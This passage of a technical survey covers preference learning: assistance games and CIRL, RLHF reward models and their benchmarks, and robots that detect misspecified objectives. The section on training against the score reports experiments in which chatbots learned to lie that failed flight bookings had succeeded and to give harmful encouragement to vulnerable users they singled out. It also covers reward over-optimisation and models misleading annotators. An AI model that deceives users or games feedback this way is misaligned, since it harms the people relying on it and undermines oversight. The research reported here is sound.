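Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example with office supplies to show why the human should change her behaviour when a robot is learning from her. She values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees what she made, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

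Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. But if she did that in the game, the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is her better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

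Teaching is worthwhile when the person is nearly indifferent, but for the other values of θ, about nine in ten, the expert's choice is already the best one. Averaged over all values, teaching adds only about 0.4% to the total reward, though it matters more when there is more to teach.

In the 2016 paper's experiment, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid for half of the available time, and then the robot started from a random place and acted alone. The reward depended on three or ten features, each strongest at one spot and weaker further away. The robot knew where the spots were but not the features' weights, which could be anywhere from −1 to 1. It learned the weights with the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes.

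The expert went straight to the spot with the highest reward and stayed there. This told the robot where the best place was, but little about anywhere else. In the paper's illustration, the teacher visited both areas of high reward, and the robot inferred a much more accurate map. To choose her path, the teacher maximised

θ · f(path) − η × ‖f(θ) − f(path)‖²

The first term is the reward she collects along her path. In the second, f(path) gives the feature counts of her path, and f(θ) gives the average counts the robot would expect from someone with her preferences. Since the robot learns by matching feature counts, she tries to keep her path's counts close to f(θ), and η sets how much reward she will give up to do so.

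Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reports the results as averages over 500 random reward functions. Regret is the reward the robot lost by not knowing θ.

| Demonstration | Regret, 3 features | Regret, 10 features | Error in weights, 3 features | Error in weights, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 11.3 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
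| Teacher | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 13.3 |

With three features, teaching removed nearly all of the regret. With ten, it removed almost three quarters, although the inferred weights were hardly closer to the true ones. The robot could apparently learn where to go without learning most of what the human cared about, which becomes a problem when it has to act in a different environment.

The teacher in this experiment was an algorithm that had an exact model of how the robot would learn from it, whereas a real person would have to guess how the robot learns.

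### A faster way to plan

The grid experiment avoided most of the computation by fixing the robot's learning method in advance and only approximating the human's best response. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to solve small games exactly without searching through the human's decision rules.

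A planner for a game like this works backwards from the last turn. It considers plans for the robot such as "make bread now, then make meat if she makes tomatoes, or more bread if she makes bread", and calculates what each plan is worth under each recipe she might want. Malik and colleagues noticed that these values already determine what she will do. She knows which recipe she wants, and if she also knows the robot's plan, she will choose the action that leads to the best result. The value of a plan σ in which the robot starts with aᴿ is therefore

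V(σ, s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ × max over aᴴ of Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) × V(σ′, s′, θ)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and σ′ is the rest of the plan after the robot sees aᴴ. This is a version of the Bellman update, the standard step in which a planner calculates the value of a situation from the values of those that can follow it. They proved that it still finds the best solution, while reducing the work at each step by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|. Replacing "max" with a Boltzmann average allows for a human who makes mistakes, as long as the robot knows how her choices depend on the values of her options.

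In the cooking game, both players receive a reward of 1 for making the recipe the human wants and 0 otherwise. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the new method solved the game in 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times faster than the old method, which took 395 seconds. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, but the new one solved the game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds. Approximate versions of the new method worked with seven ingredients, and one of the games had about 10 billion states. The kitchen accounted for most of that number, since the robot had only a few recipes to choose between.

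In a cooking game solved by Malik and colleagues, the human uses her actions to show the robot which meal she wants. A sandwich needs two pieces of bread and one of meat, and soup needs one bread, one meat and two tomatoes. The robot starts with meat, because both recipes need it. A human who ignores the robot's uncertainty might make bread at the same time, and the robot still wouldn't know which meal she wanted. In the solution, she makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would be pointless if she were alone, but here the robot can infer from it that it should make bread next.

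With three ingredients, this kind of play always produced the right meal, while ordinary IRL failed up to half the time. Malik and colleagues then paired different simulated humans with different robots. When the human taught, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time, even if she sometimes made mistakes. When she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time, or about 40% if she also made mistakes. The robot's expectations mattered much less. Averaged over all the humans, the robots that expected teaching succeeded 77% of the time, and one that expected a flawless human who didn't teach succeeded 76%. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the human's behaviour, which engineers can't program.

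So it matters whether people teach without being programmed to. In a pilot study they call very preliminary, Malik and colleagues had 12 people cook with two virtual robots. They told participants that one was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other an "observer" that would learn by watching. Across all the games, the student did better, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). It did clearly better when there were five possible recipes, and about the same with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one said she always chose ingredients that would quickly rule out the wrong recipes. These results are encouraging, but ten of the participants had technical backgrounds and each game lasted only two turns.

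### Training with a stand-in

Malik and colleagues had to specify how a human chooses. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) instead trained two neural networks together and later replaced one with a person.

The networks moved around a small grid containing ten objects of two kinds, such as lemons and plums, and had to collect all the objects of one kind. Only the first network, the principal, was told which kind, so the assistant had to infer it from the principal's movements. Both learned by trial and error over many rounds, with a shared reward and a different task each time. The assistant had a memory of the round so far but no explicit probabilities for the principal's possible goals.

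In one version, every move by the principal carried a penalty of 0.4, which gave it a reason to leave most of the work to the assistant. The principal scored 1.2 alone, 3.6 with the assistant, and 4.0 with an assistant that knew the target from the start. With an assistant that had no memory, the score was only 2.0, presumably because the assistant needed to remember what it had seen the principal do.

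Two networks trained together can easily develop signals that nobody else understands. Woodward and colleagues tried to prevent this by letting the networks communicate only through their movements, and they report that people scored significantly higher with the trained assistant than alone. This is a promising way to train a robot to interpret hints without anyone programming them in. But the assistant only had to distinguish between two possible goals, and it had trained on both.

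### Learning and helping at the same time

Many other methods learn a reward function first and then act on it. Rohin Shah and colleagues argue against this separation in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). A robot that learns and acts in one process can account for both what it expects to learn later and how its actions will affect what it learns.

Suppose the human and robot in the cooking game have two turns to make a soup that needs four ingredients. Each can prepare one ingredient per turn, so neither can waste a turn. If the robot spends the first turn watching to learn what she wants, they can't finish. If it settles on a recipe before seeing anything, it may make the wrong one. But it can prepare meat first, because that is useful either way, and decide what to do next after seeing whether she prepares tomatoes. This plan depends on information the robot doesn't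 have yet, so a robot with separate stages for learning and acting can't follow it.

A single process can also let the robot learn only what matters for its decisions, a point for which *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites Shah and colleagues. For example, if there are no tomatoes in the house, the robot doesn't need to learn whether its owner likes tomato soup.

The robot's actions can also make the human's behaviour more informative. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a maze in which the human is heading for a target and the robot, which doesn't know where the target is, can unlock doors for her. If only one route is open, the robot learns very little from watching her take it. The robot can learn much more about where she wants to go by changing which doors are open from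 one round to the next. In the paper's experiments, on mazes and randomly generated problems, this approach gave a much better estimate of the reward function than standard IRL.

Separate stages are each easier to compute, though, and they let a designer inspect a learned reward function before a robot acts on it. An engineer could alternate short periods of learning and acting to recover some of the benefit of combining them. But a robot that chose each question without planning how to use the answer would still miss plans like the one for the soup.

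### Agreeing on what actions mean

In the solution by Malik and colleagues, a human who wants a sandwich does nothing on the first turn, while in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, the human makes bread. Either action works as a signal if both players expect it, but a robot can't determine from the calculation which one a particular person will use.

Hadfield-Menell gives an example of a more serious mismatch. The human demonstrates a task somewhere without lava, and the robot later has to choose between a place with lava and one without. If there are two equally good ways to do the task, she can use one to mean that she likes lava and the other to mean that she doesn't, as part of an optimal solution. Swapping the two meanings gives an equally good solution, but if she follows the first and the robot follows the second, the robot will do the opposite of what she wants. He concludes that computing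 an optimal pair of strategies is not the same as solving the game.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) studies a game with many short rounds, in which the players can arrive at a shared code through practice. In each round, the human learns which of a finite number of preferences she currently has, then takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward. Her preference can change every round, but the changes can't depend on what the players do.

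Suppose Harriet has 30 moods and five mugs. Each morning she puts out a mug, and the robot makes her a drink after seeing only the mug. The best fixed code matches the five mugs to the drinks that together suit her moods best. Finding it is hard because each drink may suit several moods and there are too many combinations of drinks to try them all. But each extra drink adds less benefit the more drinks the code already has, a property called submodularity, so algorithms can efficiently find a code at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as good as the best one.

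Ananthakrishnan and colleagues build on these algorithms. Harriet's algorithm works out a code for both players, follows her half of it, and rarely changes it. The robot doesn't know the code, so it keeps a separate record for each mug of which drinks have earned a reward, and it keeps experimenting in case the code changes. Over T rounds, the pair's expected total reward is at least 63% of what the best fixed code would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The shortfall per round shrinks, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a way to announce changes of code, the total shortfall grows only as about T^(1/2), and halving it per round takes about four times as many rounds. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction than 63%, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory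 is false.

This result makes coordination look less hopeless, but the robot sees the reward after every round, so it can learn which drink to make without forming any belief about Harriet's mood. In CIRL, the robot can't use the reward to learn what the human wants. The guarantee also requires Harriet to choose her mugs with an online submodular maximisation algorithm, which few people would do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long interaction under one fixed preference, which is closer to the original game.

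### Choosing from a list

The preferences that these robots could consider were narrow, even where there were infinitely many of them.

| Work | What the robot doesn't know | Possible preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, grid | Weights of 3 or 10 known features | Any weights from −1 to 1 |
| Malik and colleagues, exact method | Which recipe the human wants | 2 to 6 |
| Woodward and colleagues | Which kind of object to collect | 2 |
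| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | Which preference applies this round | Any finite number |

Within these limits, the exact solutions of Malik and colleagues meet two of the five requirements particularly well. The robot keeps a full posterior over recipes and chooses its actions in light of what it still doesn't know. It can also learn from a human who makes mistakes, if it has the right model of how she makes them.

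The human model remains a weakness, because the robot depends on the human behaving roughly as the model predicts. Whether she knows what she wants also matters. In simulations in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a robot that ignored that the human was still learning what she wanted could leave her worse off than no robot.

None of these methods meets the requirement for an adequate hypothesis space outside its own small world, because somebody wrote every set of possible preferences by hand. In the cooking game, the robot considers only sandwiches and soup, so a woman who only wants toast has no way to tell it. If she makes bread, the robot takes this as evidence that she wants a sandwich. The faster update reduces the computation needed to add toast to the list, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies assistance games to the much larger world of Minecraft, but in the cooking game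 somebody still has to anticipate that a person might want toast.

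## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Developers usually teach a chatbot what people prefer with a reward model, a neural network that reads a request and an answer and scores the answer. The model can score answers about wants that the developers never listed, so the chatbot can help a woman who only wants toast even if nobody thought of toast in advance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. This is the most widely used method of learning preferences.

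### From a choice to a score

RLHF has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit the reward model to these choices, so that the chosen answers tend to get higher scores.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for answers the chatbot would hardly ever have written before, so that it doesn't drift too far.

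The second step uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Suppose Harriet asks for a soup recipe and gets a brief answer, A, and a detailed one, B. The reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.2, so the formula predicts a 69% chance that she chooses A. She chooses B, so the fitting algorithm lowers A's score and raises B's, each in proportion to the 69% predicted for A. With a step size of 0.5, the scores become 1.66 and 1.54, and the predicted chance of A falls to 53%. If she had chosen A, the scores would have moved less than half as far, because the model had already predicted that A was more likely.

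A real network computes every answer's score from the same weights, so one adjustment also changes the scores of other brief and detailed recipes. This gives the learner a reason to expect that one case resembles another, which the robot with unrelated moments lacked.

The formula is Boltzmann rationality with two options. It has no separate β, because someone who chooses twice as reliably produces the same data as someone who cares twice as much. Random mistakes do little harm. If 69 out of 100 people choose A over B, the two scores settle 0.8 apart, and the other 31 choices only keep the gap from growing. But if the same irrelevant feature, such as neat formatting, sways everybody, the reward model learns to reward it.

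### Backflips in under an hour

RLHF in this form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Researchers had trained machines on human comparisons before, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game. People typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair, and each experiment required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

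| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight standard robot tasks | 700 each | Mostly close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear learning on most, as good as the true reward or better on some |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A running robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
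| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Stayed level much of the time |

The last three tasks had no reward function, and a person can't easily demonstrate a backflip with a one-legged robot. But she can recognise a good one, which is all the method requires. The researchers gave the feedback on these three tasks themselves, so the results are weaker evidence that anybody could give useful feedback. For most of the standard tasks, contractors gave the feedback after reading a one- or two-sentence description.

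Agents sometimes learned better from human feedback than from the game's own score. In the racing game Enduro, the score rises only when the player overtakes another car, which rarely happens by chance, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, however, an agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were hard to follow.

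Christiano and colleagues remark that their work could count as a specific case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which the human can only state preferences. This is a big restriction, because in the cooking game a person could feed herself and inform the robot at the same time by preparing tomatoes. Here she can only say which of two clips she prefers, and she doesn't choose the clips.

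The model of the human is also simple. The formula gives a mistake almost no probability when one clip is far better, but people get distracted. So the researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the predicted probability of either choice to 95%.

### How often the scores are right

*RewardBench 2* (Saumya Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for the reward models used to train chatbots, tests whether a model gives the highest score to the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model tested, an open one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". *Skill-RM* (2026), which uses a larger language model as a judge, reported 85.0%.

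RM-Bench, another benchmark, bears more directly on human error. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that it combines planted mistakes with superficial polish, so a reward model does well only if it ranks responses by substance rather than style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores for one Skywork model from the earlier series, which got 88.9% on the easy pairs and 42.1% on the hard ones, where random guessing would average 50%. An 8-billion-parameter model from the newer series scored 91.9% and 70.1%, so developers have reduced this weakness but not removed it.

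These tests mostly have right answers. Predicting what people choose is harder. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared about two dozen reward models and language-model judges on several benchmarks. The best result on human preference was 70.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The same model scored 78.2% on RewardBench 2.

The 70.6% figure may be less bad than it looks, because people disagree. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only about 63% between annotators on a widely used set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. If three-quarters of people prefer the same answer in every pair, two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. A reward model that always picks the popular answer would match a random person's choice 75% of the time, which is the most any single ranking can achieve at that level of agreement. The 63% and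 the 70.6% come from different data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the remaining error comes from using one score to represent everybody rather than from failing to learn what most people like.

### When people differ for reasons nobody recorded

The network can represent far more reward functions than the 22 road features in Pittsburgh allowed. But its only inputs are the request and the answer, so it can't represent a preference that depends on who is asking, or when. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that influences people's choices but isn't given to the reward model "hidden context". Their examples include the day of the week, which also affects whether Harriet buys paperclips. A reward model fitted to her week without the dates would predict a 29% chance (two in seven) of a purchase every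 day.

In the paper's main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. It asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else.

Suppose four in five students are well off and find the information a nuisance, with a value of −1, while the others value it at +20. Including it is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2 on average. But the answer that includes it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores that answer 1.4 lower than the alternative, and the chatbot learns to leave the information out. The score would be the same if the information were worth +2,000 to the poorer students, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much.

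Siththaranjan and colleagues proved what the reward model learns in general. If every pair of answers is equally likely to come up for comparison, it ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the others. Borda counts can give strange results. Suppose people compare three soup recipes:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
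|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Brief | Detailed | Rambling |
| 40% | Detailed | Rambling | Brief |

The brief recipe beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. The detailed recipe beats the brief one 40% of the time and the rambling one 100% of the time, so its average is 70%. The detailed recipe gets the top score even though most people prefer the brief one. If the developers drop the rambling recipe, which nobody likes best, the brief one wins. The majority could also make the brief recipe win if they all falsely claimed to prefer the rambling recipe to the detailed one, which would lower the detailed recipe's average to 40%.

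Pooling is sometimes less harmful. If the hidden influences add the same kind of random variation to every answer, the reward model ranks the answers by their average value to people. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Distributional preference learning replaces the single score for each answer with a distribution over possible scores. One version predicts a mean and a variance for each answer, and another assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of scores. When the same kind of answer wins easily in some comparisons and loses easily in others, a wide distribution fits the data better than a single middling score.

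Researchers trained a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons. In half of these, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the more harmless one, but the training data didn't show which criterion they had used. The researchers then tested the model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

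| Reward model | Comparisons used | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, using the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model did no better than the ordinary one when the researchers used its average score. It did better when they judged each answer by a score near the bottom of its spread, which penalises answers that people would rate very differently depending on the question they thought they were answering. The model's scores also indicated that the data mixed two kinds of comparison. Differences between answers explained 63% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, 53% when it was trained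 on harmlessness comparisons alone, and 41% when it was trained on both.

A robot in the assistance game needs more than this. A wide spread for the Pell Grant answer is a reasonable prior for a student who is new to the chatbot, since there is a one-in-five chance that she badly needs it. But the method models each answer's spread separately. If the student mentions that she likes hearing about cheap student housing, the model doesn't raise its estimate of how likely she is to want the grant information. To learn about her in particular, it would have to represent which answers the same people tend to like.

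### Fitting a reward model to one person

*UXBench Pro* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for mainly measuring correctness or usefulness for training, which shows little about whether a reward model captures what different users want. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a test from 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question came with about five things the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered these things and another that deliberately avoided them.

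The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. But the researchers gave the models no information about the user in this test, so it measured how well general taste predicts individual taste. The results may overstate even that, because human raters found the rejected answers slightly less helpful in general (4.3 to 4.55 out of 5, against 4.9 or more for the chosen ones).

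Adding the user's earlier questions to the reward model's input made it less accurate, because its training had not prepared it to use them. Adding a separate network that first predicted from the user's history what she would want usually brought accuracy back to the starting level, and often above it. A language model given the user's actual list of preferences agreed with the human raters on 97.5% of the pairs. So current models can judge an answer against known preferences almost perfectly. The hard part is inferring those preferences from what the person has done, which is the problem CIRL addresses.

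Ma and colleagues also tested four methods designed for personal reward models. All started from the same 8-billion-parameter language model as an ordinary reward model, which scored between 58% and 61%.

| Method | Accuracy across the three subjects |
|---|---|
| GPO | 59% to 68% |
| VPL | 58% to 67% |
| SynthesizeMe | 58% to 62% |
| PAL | 49% to 51% |

GPO and VPL clearly outperformed the ordinary model on two of the three subjects, while PAL did no better than guessing. The test was hard on these methods because some methods of this kind learn from several choices by the same person, and here each user had asked only one question. The results are better evidence of how little one can infer from a single question than of what these methods could do with a month of someone's choices.

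### Training against the score

A reward model can rank nearly every pair of answers correctly and still be a bad thing to optimise. Suppose it ranks ordinary answers perfectly, but one answer in a hundred has a flaw, such as confident invented detail, that makes the model score it above all ordinary answers. The model would still rank about 98% of random pairs correctly. Suppose also that a chatbot writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score, that the quality of ordinary answers varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that flawed answers are worth −2.

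| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner is flawed | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.9 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.2 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.3 |
| 256 | 92% | −1.6 |

The score keeps rising as the chatbot writes more answers, but after a certain point the quality falls. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect because it also searches for whatever scores highest, which leads the chatbot to produce answers unlike those that people compared.

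In one of Christiano and colleagues' tests on the game of Pong, a program that knew the true score stood in for the human judges and made all its comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of what mattered. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Wang and colleagues tested reward models on five kinds of problem with checkable answers. Several stopped improving, or got worse, as the number of answers to choose from rose towards 32.

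Benchmark accuracy is therefore only a loose guide to how well a trained system will perform. Saumya Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with how well 113 reward models picked the best of 16 answers. But when they used 17 reward models to train chatbots by reinforcement learning, models scoring from about 50 to 68 produced almost equally good chatbots. Some top-scoring models produced much worse ones because they were built from a different language model than the chatbot was.

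In all these cases, the score mispredicts what people would choose. People can also choose something that is bad for them, and predicting their choices better doesn't help with that. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained chatbots over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or theft, and the chatbot learned to give it.

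The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second setting susceptible to this and had the rest give harmful encouragement low ratings. The chatbot learned to identify the susceptible users from how they described themselves, and gave them harmful advice while behaving well with everyone else. This is a kind of personalisation, and on average it pleases users more than treating them all alike.

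Two countermeasures worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, improved the chatbot's results on safety benchmarks but hardly reduced the harmful encouragement. It often helped to have a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking case, the chatbot then stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to spot.

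Language models played all the users, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, so the experiments don't show how common this would be. They also trained the chatbot directly on the ratings, without a reward model. Williams and colleagues argue that the cause is flawed feedback rather than the particular algorithm, which seems right. They cite a user study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught language models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. Annotators are less vulnerable than users in one respect, because a chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge it.

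In an assistance game, a thumbs-up is evidence about the human's preferences, θ, and the reward depends on θ rather than on the thumbs-up. A robot therefore gains nothing from the approval of someone it has harmed, provided its model of the human allows for people approving of things that hurt them. RLHF and related methods drop this distinction between evidence and reward because they train the system to get approval.

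### Putting the uncertainty back

A reward model usually gives a single score without indicating how reliable it is. Developers also usually stop updating it before they use it to train the chatbot, so it can't learn from the chatbot's new behaviour, which loses the benefits of learning while acting. Defenders of reward models can answer that both limitations are avoidable, because developers can measure a reward model's uncertainty and collect more comparisons during training.

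In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. Where the three agree, the existing comparisons are probably enough, and where they differ, another would be useful. The researchers generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the ones on which the models disagreed most. This substitute for a posterior takes little computation and gives the robot a rough way to decide what to ask. The results were mixed, and on some tasks the method did worse than choosing pairs at random. The agent also trained on the average of the three scores, so disagreement between the models did not make it more careful.

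A Bayesian reward model would compute the posterior properly. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli did this in 2012 for comparisons between short clips of behaviour, but they simulated the human answers with the same model they used to interpret them. Christiano and colleagues doubted that the method would extend to complex tasks or real people. Researchers can't compute the posterior exactly for a large neural network, so they have to approximate it.

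Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training, and not only at the start, improved the agent's performance and kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. The labour for 5,000 comparisons cost only about 36 dollars at the American minimum wage. But the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained also received new feedback in every round, and they learned from it to lie about bookings. More rounds of feedback correct the mistakes that people can see, but keep rewarding any that people can't see or that they like.

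More recent work by Wang and colleagues gets much more information from a reward model's uncertainty. Their model draws 32 possible scores for each answer using a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. They tested it on data in which several people had rated the same answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. In 43% of cases, the ratings were at least two points apart. The model detected disagreement, but with many false alarms. Its scores fell into separate clusters for 63% of the answers that split people into high and low raters, and for 38% of the answers on which people roughly agreed.

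They then let the model skip the pairs where its predictions were most uncertain. On one benchmark, its accuracy at picking the more helpful of two answers rose from 80.8% over all pairs to 88.1% when it could skip the most uncertain 30%. When it had to choose every time, favouring answers with a narrow spread improved its results by less than half a percentage point. The model's uncertainty estimates are therefore much more useful when it can pass the hard cases to someone else.

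Neither approach captures every source of uncertainty. Several reward models trained on samples of the same data will disagree where there are too few comparisons. But after a million comparisons about the Pell Grant, they would all agree that students don't want to hear about it. Distributional preference learning would show that students differ, but its inventors say it doesn't represent the uncertainty that comes from limited data. *RewardUQ* (2026) proposes scoring such models on whether their confident predictions are right as well as on their overall accuracy, which is close to the test of uncertainty that CIRL requires.

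Developers use the reward model to train the chatbot. Unless they also use it to choose between finished answers, it plays no part when Harriet talks to the chatbot. If the reward model was uncertain whether people like her want the cheap hotel or the quiet one, training doesn't pass that uncertainty on to the chatbot, which learns only which answer scored higher on average. The chatbot will ask her which she prefers if the people who compared answers tended to favour ones that asked. Otherwise it will probably just recommend a hotel.

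## Robots that detect a preference they cannot represent

Russell's remark in *Human Compatible* (2019) concerned a robot that notices a gap in its list of attributes and then finds out what is missing. In 2018, roboticists at Berkeley, Russell's university, published a study of a robot arm that could notice such a gap. In 2020, they added the ability to find out what was missing.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay further away from her. The robot's list of features includes distance from the table but not distance from people. An ordinary learning method treats every push as evidence about a listed feature, so the robot changes how close it keeps to the table. The paper's method detects that her push would be an odd way to correct the distance from the table, so it learns little from the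 push.

### Reliability as a warning sign

As the paperclip example showed, a posterior alone doesn't reveal that all of the robot's hypotheses fit badly. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, add a check on whether any of them fits. Researchers usually fix β, the person's reliability in the Boltzmann model, in advance. Here the robot infers it along with her preferences:

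P(θ, β | path) ∝ P(path | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the path under θ)

Suppose someone guides the arm along a path by hand. If the path is nearly the best one under some θ, the most likely explanation is that she has those preferences and chooses reliably. If the path is poor under every θ, the best remaining explanation is that she moves almost at random, so the robot shifts probability toward low values of β. (In the paperclip example, "always 12" fits Harriet's week best when β is about 0.024, a quarter of the value the robot assumed.) The lower β is, the less her path changes the robot's beliefs about her preferences.

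The researchers asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered three features: efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. To keep the calculation manageable, it considered only 19 combinations of feature weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

| What people tried to do | Did the robot have this feature? | What it inferred |
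|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right preference, with high β, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear preference, and low β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | In some cases, a confident belief that they wanted to avoid the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Nothing clear from one demonstration, but the right preference from all 12 |

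The third case is the most worrying. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop, so a wrong hypothesis explained them well and the robot could not detect the error from them. Other people's paths went near the laptop, and the robot's confidence fell once it had seen all 12.

In the fourth case, the robot had the right feature but an inaccurate model of how people move. The mathematically best path lowers the cup to the table at once and keeps it there, but most people lowered it gradually, so their movements looked unreliable to the robot. A low β can mean a missing feature, an inaccurate human model or a clumsy person, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the first two.

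### Learning less from a push

A push lasts only a moment and the robot has to respond to it immediately, so the researchers replaced the full calculation with a shortcut. The robot asks how much effort the person wasted if she was trying to change one of the features it knows about:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here, u is her push, and u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. k is the number of directions in which she could push, and λ represents how much people dislike effort.

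In an invented example with two directions and λ = 1, a robot can represent only height. A person pushes its arm with 3 units of force downwards and 0.5 sideways. The smallest push with the same effect on height is 3 units, so the waste is (3² + 0.5²) − 3² = 0.25 and β̂ is 4. If the person instead pushes 3 units downwards and 4 sideways, the waste is 16 and β̂ is about 0.06. The second push was probably meant to correct something other than height.

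To learn which values of β̂ should count as low, the researchers recorded single pushes from 12 more people, knowing in each case what the person was trying to correct. The robot could then turn β̂ into a probability p that a push concerned a feature it had. It updates its weights by

change in θ = −α × p × (features of the corrected path − features of the old path)

where α is a step size. The minus sign is there because these weights measure costs. Earlier methods in effect set p to 1 for every push.

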